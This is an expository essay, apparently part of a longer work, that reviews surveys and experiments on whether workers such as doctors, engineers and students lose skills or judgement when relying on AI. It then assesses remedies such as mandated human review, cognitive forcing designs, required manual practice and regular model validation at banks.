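Researchers often ask workers how well they would do without their software, because a survey costs far less than a flight simulator or a hospital trial and can cover many jobs at once. Most workers can only guess, so their answers are weak evidence of what they can still do, but reasonable evidence of what they worry about and how they work.

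### When people say they think critically

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each respondent described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had done any critical thinking and whether thinking took more or less effort than it would have without AI.

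Workers reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59 per cent. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do the task. The odds that someone reported critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI. For example, a person with a 60 per cent chance of reporting it would have about a 43 per cent chance if their confidence in the AI were one point higher. The odds were about 30 per cent higher for each extra point of confidence that they could do the task themselves.

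The survey measured trust in AI and critical thinking at the same time, so it can't show whether trust came first and made people think less. People may also trust AI most on tasks it does well, where checking is least worthwhile. One respondent had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and saw no need to think critically about something so simple. Nobody checked whether the AI's output was right in any of the 936 examples, so the survey can't separate sensible trust from complacency.

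Some other reasons for not thinking critically had little to do with trust. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team, much as the mathematicians and mortgage analysts at Moody's could each assume the others were watching.

The respondents mostly described critical thinking as what Argyris would have called single-loop learning. In written answers, 125 of the 319 described checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only six described working out their goals before using the tool. More may have done so without mentioning it, and the examples of critical thinking Lee and colleagues showed them beforehand were mainly about checking output. Still, the loan officer who confirmed the roofer's payslips were genuine could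 truthfully have answered yes to the question about critical thinking, although she never questioned the payslip rule.

Most respondents said that AI made thinking easier. Between 69 and 79 per cent reported less effort for activities such as recalling facts and breaking down a problem, but only 55 per cent did for evaluating the quality of work. About 16 per cent said that evaluation took more effort. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that "less effort" is ambiguous. The AI might have supported people's thinking or done it for them, or they might have thought less. They might also have confused the effort of thinking with the effort of the whole task.

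### Doctors' and nurses' worries about skill loss

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article in *Nature*, reported that 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses in March 2026. With samples this small, the difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance.

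The question "How concerned are you about deskilling?" doesn't mention the respondent's own skills, so a doctor who worried only about medical students could have said she was very concerned. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,163 physicians answered in January and February, asked about different groups separately.

| Whose skills AI might erode | Physicians who rated their concern 4 or 5 out of 5 |
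|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Themselves | 28% |

Judging by this larger survey, most American doctors expect skill loss to happen mainly to other people. They may be right about trainees, who could fail to acquire skills that older doctors already have. Physicians in their first ten years of practice were also more likely to worry about their own skills (35 per cent) than were those with over 30 years' experience (21 per cent).

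The gap between the physicians' worry about colleagues and their worry about themselves is harder to justify, because they are one another's colleagues. Some are probably too optimistic about themselves. But a doctor with 25 colleagues may expect two or three of them to become careless, and so worry about "colleagues" without thinking she is safer than average.

Wolters Kluwer also found that 73 per cent of doctors and nurses were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. The survey did not test whether they could, but when Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms, wrong AI suggestions often misled even the most experienced. In the Wolters Kluwer report, 77 per cent of clinicians said they verify AI output, a separate finding from the 77 per cent figure on deskilling. The company sells UpToDate,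 a clinical reference database that the report names as a trusted place to check AI answers, so it benefits if clinicians worry about AI and verify its output.

These worries are mostly about the future. The share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43 per cent in 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, so many of those surveyed had used it for about a year or less. That is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, and doctors would have had even less time to notice any loss.

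### Engineers who supervise a model's code

At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code, so engineers there are among the first to supervise work they used to do themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, up from 28 per cent a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely when the stakes were high.

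Several engineers thought their skills were fading or that they were learning less. One used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now had to ask the AI. Another pointed out that someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant and learns how the system works along the way, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. While reading that code, an engineer might also come across an assumption that no longer holds.

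The engineers disagreed about how much losing skills matters. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but expected the skills to return if they were ever needed. That may be optimistic, since the Finnish accountants who lost their software were still rebuilding their skills two years later. Another engineer thought fear of getting rusty made sense only if programming might go back to how it was before AI, which they did not expect.

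Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision": engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer worried much more about losing the skills needed for supervision than about being unable to do the work alone. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might propose. The engineer said only an experienced person would recognise the problem. Senior engineers can draw on years of programming without AI when they check such work, and one said they would be more worried if they were earlier in their career.

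Trust also grew with use. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had at first used only for unfamiliar routes but now followed on their daily commute because they trusted it to consider all the options. Anthropic's usage logs fit this account. Between February and August 2025, the average number of times a person stepped in during a coding session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The logs are better evidence of changed habits than people's memories, but they don't show how carefully engineers read the finished code.

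The study cannot establish how common these worries were, because none of the 24 questions in its questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is about losing skills. The remarks on skill come from the interviews. The first survey question requests the respondent's name, which may have discouraged staff from criticising their employer's product. People with strong opinions about Claude were also probably more likely to respond. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The models have improved greatly since August 2025, and engineers probably delegate more now than they did then.

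### Confidence compared with test results

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) questioned students and academic staff at a German campus three times over about six months. Unusually, they both asked people to rate themselves and tested them. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The share who were confident that they could check the answer to a difficult problem was 85.7 per cent in the first round, 91.4 in the second and 68.1 in the third.

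The three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so a few answers could account for the drop from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent. The percentages for the three rounds correspond to 18 of 21 people, 32 of 35 and 15 of 22. If four more people in the last round had said they were confident, there would have been no fall. The participants also changed. At least 15 of those in the second round were new, at least 13 had left by the third, and the share of students rose from 43 to 61 per cent between the first round and the last. The fall could therefore have happened without anyone becoming less confident. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

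The tests are more informative. In each round, participants tried the same four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. One of the easier problems was to determine whether a triangle had a right angle, and the hardest was to maximise a profit within certain limits.

| Problem and round | Thought their answer was right | Said they could prove it | Got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, first | 89% | 94% | 85% |
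| Triangle, second | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Triangle, third | 94% | 81% | 81% |
| Profit, first | 64% | 67% | 50% |
| Profit, second | 81% | 64% | 47% |
| Profit, third | 94% | 80% | 48% |

On the triangle problem, the share of people who said they could prove their answer fell by 13 points, to match the share who got it right. The exact match is a coincidence, because proving an answer is harder than getting it right and the two percentages come from partly different people. But the result illustrates why falling confidence can be good news. Someone who has caught ChatGPT in a few convincing mistakes may have learned how hard checking is, and so may check more carefully.

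On the profit problem, people became much more confident but no more accurate. Hümmer and colleagues found that, by the end, 94 per cent were confident in their answer and 48 per cent were correct, a gap of 46 points. (One of their tables gives 13 per cent correct, but the count of 11 out of 23 confirms 48.) The gap is uncertain because not everyone answered the question about confidence, and the 94 per cent must be 15 people out of 16. Only 11 people in the whole round got the problem right, so at least four of those 15 were wrong, and possibly many more.

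The same study therefore found both falling and rising confidence. The share of people who thought they could check an answer to complex problems in general fell from 65 per cent in the first round to 59 per cent in the last, but the share who thought they could prove their answer to the profit problem in front of them rose. The general question alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

### Losses that people don't notice

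People can misjudge how AI affects their work even when they have just finished it. Anthropic cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up on code they knew well. Those developers were judging recent work, but workers judging whether their skills have eroded must compare their ability now with their ability years ago, usually without having tried the task since. The accountants at AccComp did not notice that they had lost skills until the software was gone.

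Failing to learn a skill may be even harder to notice, because the person has no earlier ability to compare with. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had an assistant all finished their tasks, and only the quiz showed how little they had learned. In an ordinary job, without a quiz, their main evidence of learning would have been the finished work.

How much workers say they worry about their skills is therefore weak evidence of whether those skills have declined. Worry can come from experience, as it seems to for some of Anthropic's engineers, but also from news articles about deskilling. Questions about specific habits are easier to answer accurately. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested knew that they had not recently practised using radio beacons, and they had trouble with them in the test. An employer could ask staff when they last did a task without the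 software, then test some of those who can't remember.

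## Tests of remedies: human review, forced reflection and continued practice

Employers have several remedies when staff can no longer work without the software or nobody remembers why a rule exists. Lawmakers have mostly required a human reviewer. Researchers have tested screens that make people think before they see the machine's answer. Aviation and nuclear power regulators ask for regular practice, and bank supervisors expect banks to review their models on a schedule.

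### Laws that require a person in the process

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

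The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the invented bank could say that a person made the decision since a loan officer looked at the roofer's file. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right to contest a refusal probably helps the roofer more than the review did, because she can send in last year's tax return, which the officer never saw.

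Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

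The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the bank doesn't have to comply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves in practice.

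### Whether reviewers correct errors or add them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, since they often accept wrong outputs and often make decisions worse when they override the algorithm. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

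Research on people working with AI mostly supports the claim about ability. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people combined with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. It also cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also found that people didn't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and followed advice too little overall. A reviewer who often overrules the software may therefore be no better a safeguard than one who never does.

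A reviewer can still be useful even if the reviewer and the algorithm together do worse than the better of the two alone. A bank might accept slightly less accurate decisions to have someone who can listen to refused applicants. Green's argument is strong against using review to excuse a bad algorithm, but weaker against giving people somewhere to appeal.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It gives examples of reviewers who had the formal power to overrule an algorithm but could hardly use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local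 managers discouraged or banned changes. In Spain, an audit of a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. They may have done so out of deference to the system or because it was usually right.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. If the loan officer lacked only the relevant information, the roofer would still be refused.

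Good intentions are hard to guarantee as well. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a bias is profitable, a reviewer on the company's payroll is therefore an unreliable check on it. (The EDPS also blames Robodebt on reviewers with the wrong incentives, but that scheme had removed officers from most cases.)

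Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This lets people question assumptions while they are still easy to change. It also takes time and depends on the agency being candid. Officials were not candid when they took Robodebt to Cabinet.

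### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the best-known test of these functions with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

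In an online experiment, 199 people saw a series of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing designs, in which they had to choose first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked for it. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs.

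| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist wrong suggestions, although they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It did not significantly improve results overall. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people got about 72 per cent of questions right if they saw it at once and about 67 per cent if they were forced to think. Forcing probably led them to reject some good advice too.

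That difference of 5 points is uncertain, but it matters when the software is usually right. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong once in 100 questions, forcing would add about 0.2 correct answers per 100 and lose about 5. Forcing would then be worth using only if missing the AI's error did far more harm than rejecting its good advice. A hospital might accept those losses to avoid missing a cancer, but a bank that pre-fills addresses would not.

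Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, though their data are more mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient identifications from 8 to 29 per cent among people above the median on this trait, and almost as much among the rest, from 9 to 26 per cent. The groups differed more on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement. Users also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

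Later results don't show a reliable benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, but it also means that a bad suggestion can still worsen an expert's judgement after they have formed a view.

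In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI goes first, using 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85 per cent on written cases when the AI went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better. The AI did well on these cases by itself and the researchers had not planted errors in its answers, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how well they resist bad advice.

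In the same trial, when the doctor went first, the software received the doctor's answers before giving its own list, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, that list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the software went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to get the software's answer before giving it the person's.

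*Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a person makes the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human decisions, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people alone did no better than a coin flip. However, someone has to fully assess every case, which removes much of the saving from automation.

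A less demanding option is to warn people when advice looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, but the physicians were partly relying on more software, and the light would presumably stay green if all the models shared a mistaken belief.

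None of these designs makes anyone question an assumption if the person and the software work from the same information. An officer who decides before seeing the score but has only the roofer's three winter payslips will probably refuse the loan too. An officer who also has a year of bank statements may approve it, and the disagreement would give the bank a reason to look at the payslip rule.

### Practising without the tool

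In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient at flying by hand, and had limited means of finding out how often they flew that way. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the guidance had changed pilots' habits or skill. The best evidence that practice helps is still the finding that pilots who have flown more recently do better in simulators.

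Some rules require a minimum amount of practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This is easy to enforce, but landings do little to maintain the skill of navigating without a computer, which the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with. The rules for US nuclear reactor operators are more thorough. An operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events. Because the rules include tests, a regulator can notice when the required hours are not enough. But the rules apply to every operator, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much skill they preserve.

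A simple model, made up for illustration, shows how the amount of practice could matter. Let *s* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1. In each period she loses a share *d* of it, and practice closes part of the gap between her skill and 1. How much depends on her learning rate *g* and on *p*, the share of work she does by hand:

*next skill* = (1 − *d*)*s* + *gp*(1 − *s*)

Skill stops changing when the loss, *ds*, equals the gain, *gp*(1 − *s*). This happens at

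*s* = *gp* / (*d* + *gp*)

With *d* at 0.05 and *g* at 0.5, the results are:

| Share of work done by hand | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.91 |

The first few hours of practice add the most skill. Raising the share of work done by hand from 2 to 10 per cent adds 0.33, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent adds only 0.08. Skill also declines slowly. An officer who used to do everything by hand and now does 10 per cent would still have a skill of 0.74 after five periods and 0.64 after ten, so a test soon after the software arrives would make the arrangement look safer than it is.

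The numbers depend heavily on the assumed rates. If she lost only 1 per cent of her skill each period, 10 per cent practice would keep it at 0.83. A bank would have to measure both rates for its own staff before using such a model to set a quota.

The extra staff time is easier to work out. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 applications a month, and assessing one by hand takes 50 minutes longer. Assessing 10 per cent of them by hand would add about 83 hours a month, roughly half of a full-time job. Assessing half of all applications by hand would add about 417 hours.

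### Formal models of keeping people ready

In the simple model, the reliability of the software matters only if it leads the bank to cut practice. Singh and colleagues give reliability a direct role. Their model covers workers who are less productive than the AI when it works and must take over when it fails. A firm decides how closely to involve these workers, which lowers output now but can build skill for later. The level of involvement that just keeps a worker's skill steady is

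*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of erosion, φ is the rate of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. With the rates used in one of the paper's examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a worker must be involved in about 57 per cent of the workflow if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, the figure is about 92 per cent, because workers get less practice at handling failures. This is close to Bainbridge's irony in mathematical form.

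In this model, a firm that cares only about having a fallback involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change employers, involving the more skilled ones can help attract them, since they value jobs that build their skills. But a rival may hire these workers later and benefit from skills it did not pay for, so firms may invest too little in building skills.

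This advice depends on strong assumptions. The model has only two periods, and the firm knows how fast skill grows and fades. In the model, workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they practise, which is hard to reconcile with the research on unused skills. A firm that followed the model literally might neglect the experts it most needs in a crisis.

Gan and Gan, whose model predicts that a better automated checker can leave people less prepared for its failure, focus on how much skill an organisation should hold in reserve. They calculate next period's capability as what remains from this period plus the effect of new practice and training. Because training takes time to work, retraining people after a breakdown is too late for the decisions they must make in the meantime. For example, if staff need a capability of 1, lose 10 per cent of their capability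 each period, and new training takes four periods to help, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37.

An organisation that minimises its expected costs may choose less than that, because breakdowns are rare. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors during a breakdown adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, but about 15 per cent with the best one. The organisation could also accept more false alarms. With the best checker, letting staff wrongly object to 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent raises the share of errors they catch at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but it also quadruples the number of false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

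Their practical advice resembles the reactor rules. They recommend that an organisation plant known errors among verified cases, test people regularly without the checker, and count false alarms as well as misses. It should also set a minimum amount of unaided work and supervise anyone who falls below it until they catch up. The advice is good even if their model is wrong, because the tests would show whether skills were holding up with less practice than the model requires.

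The model assumes that people add evidence of their own and that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. Both assumptions can fail under the payslip rule, because officers may use the same form as the software and they aren't told when it has failed. Planted errors won't fully solve this, since somebody has to think of an error before planting it. Practice could help, but only if officers work from fuller records, because otherwise they would be practising the payslip rule by hand.

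### Reviewing the rules themselves

Banks already have a procedure for questioning models. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It told banks to review each model at least once a year and to have it validated by people with some independence from its developers. Validators should examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, monitor whether it still suits current conditions, and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough standing to get the model changed.

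The invented bank could pass the comparison with outcomes, because the roofers it refuses have no repayment record. A validator would find the problem only by asking where the figure for annual income comes from. Someone who takes that figure as given could validate the formula every year without noticing the payslip rule. Moody's updated its economic data every quarter, so a frequent schedule doesn't guarantee that people ask about the right things.

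Override logs can help managers find rules that may need changing. Suppose officers overturn 4 per cent of all refusals but 35 per cent of refusals of building workers, and often give "seasonal pay" as the reason. Each officer saw only a few odd cases, but a manager who sees the combined figures has good grounds to change the rule. The 2011 guidance likewise treats frequent overrides as a sign that a model may need revision. But the log will be nearly empty if managers punish overrides, as some did in Polish job centres. It will also omit cases that officers never see, and the bank's officers see only refusals close to the threshold.

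Reviewing a random sample of refusals would fill part of that gap. If one refusal in 50 is a wrongly refused seasonal worker, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need access to each applicant's full-year income, or the wrong refusals would look correct again. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after they have affected people, and that people outside the sample may get no help. It recommends using the findings to update the system, which would at least help later applicants.

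A rule with an expiry date lapses unless someone makes a case for keeping it, instead of staying in force by default. The bank could let the payslip rule expire after two years, with officers assessing incomes by hand until somebody renews it. To renew it, the team might have to compare the software's estimates with the actual annual incomes of 100 recent applicants, including some the software refused. That would be much harder to do without thinking than confirming on a form that the rule is still appropriate.

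Expiry dates on rules create work, and too many could defeat their purpose. If a bank had 400 rules that each expired yearly, staff would have to renew about eight a week and would soon learn to approve them in batches. It would make more sense to put dates only on the few rules that affect many people and depend on conditions likely to change.

The EDPS also describes a proposal by Johann Laux to limit how long people serve as overseers or to rotate them. As in March's simulation, newcomers can bring views that veterans have given up. However, a newcomer may lack the experience to recognise a bad rule, so the bank might do better to rotate experienced officers between products than to replace them.

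Neither the 2011 guidance nor the EDPS's analysis measures how often validation, logs or rotation leads an organisation to change an assumption. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so outsiders can't easily count the changes. A large bank could test expiry dates by assigning them at random to half of a set of comparable rules. After three years, it could compare how many rules staff had changed in each half and check whether the changes had made decisions more accurate.
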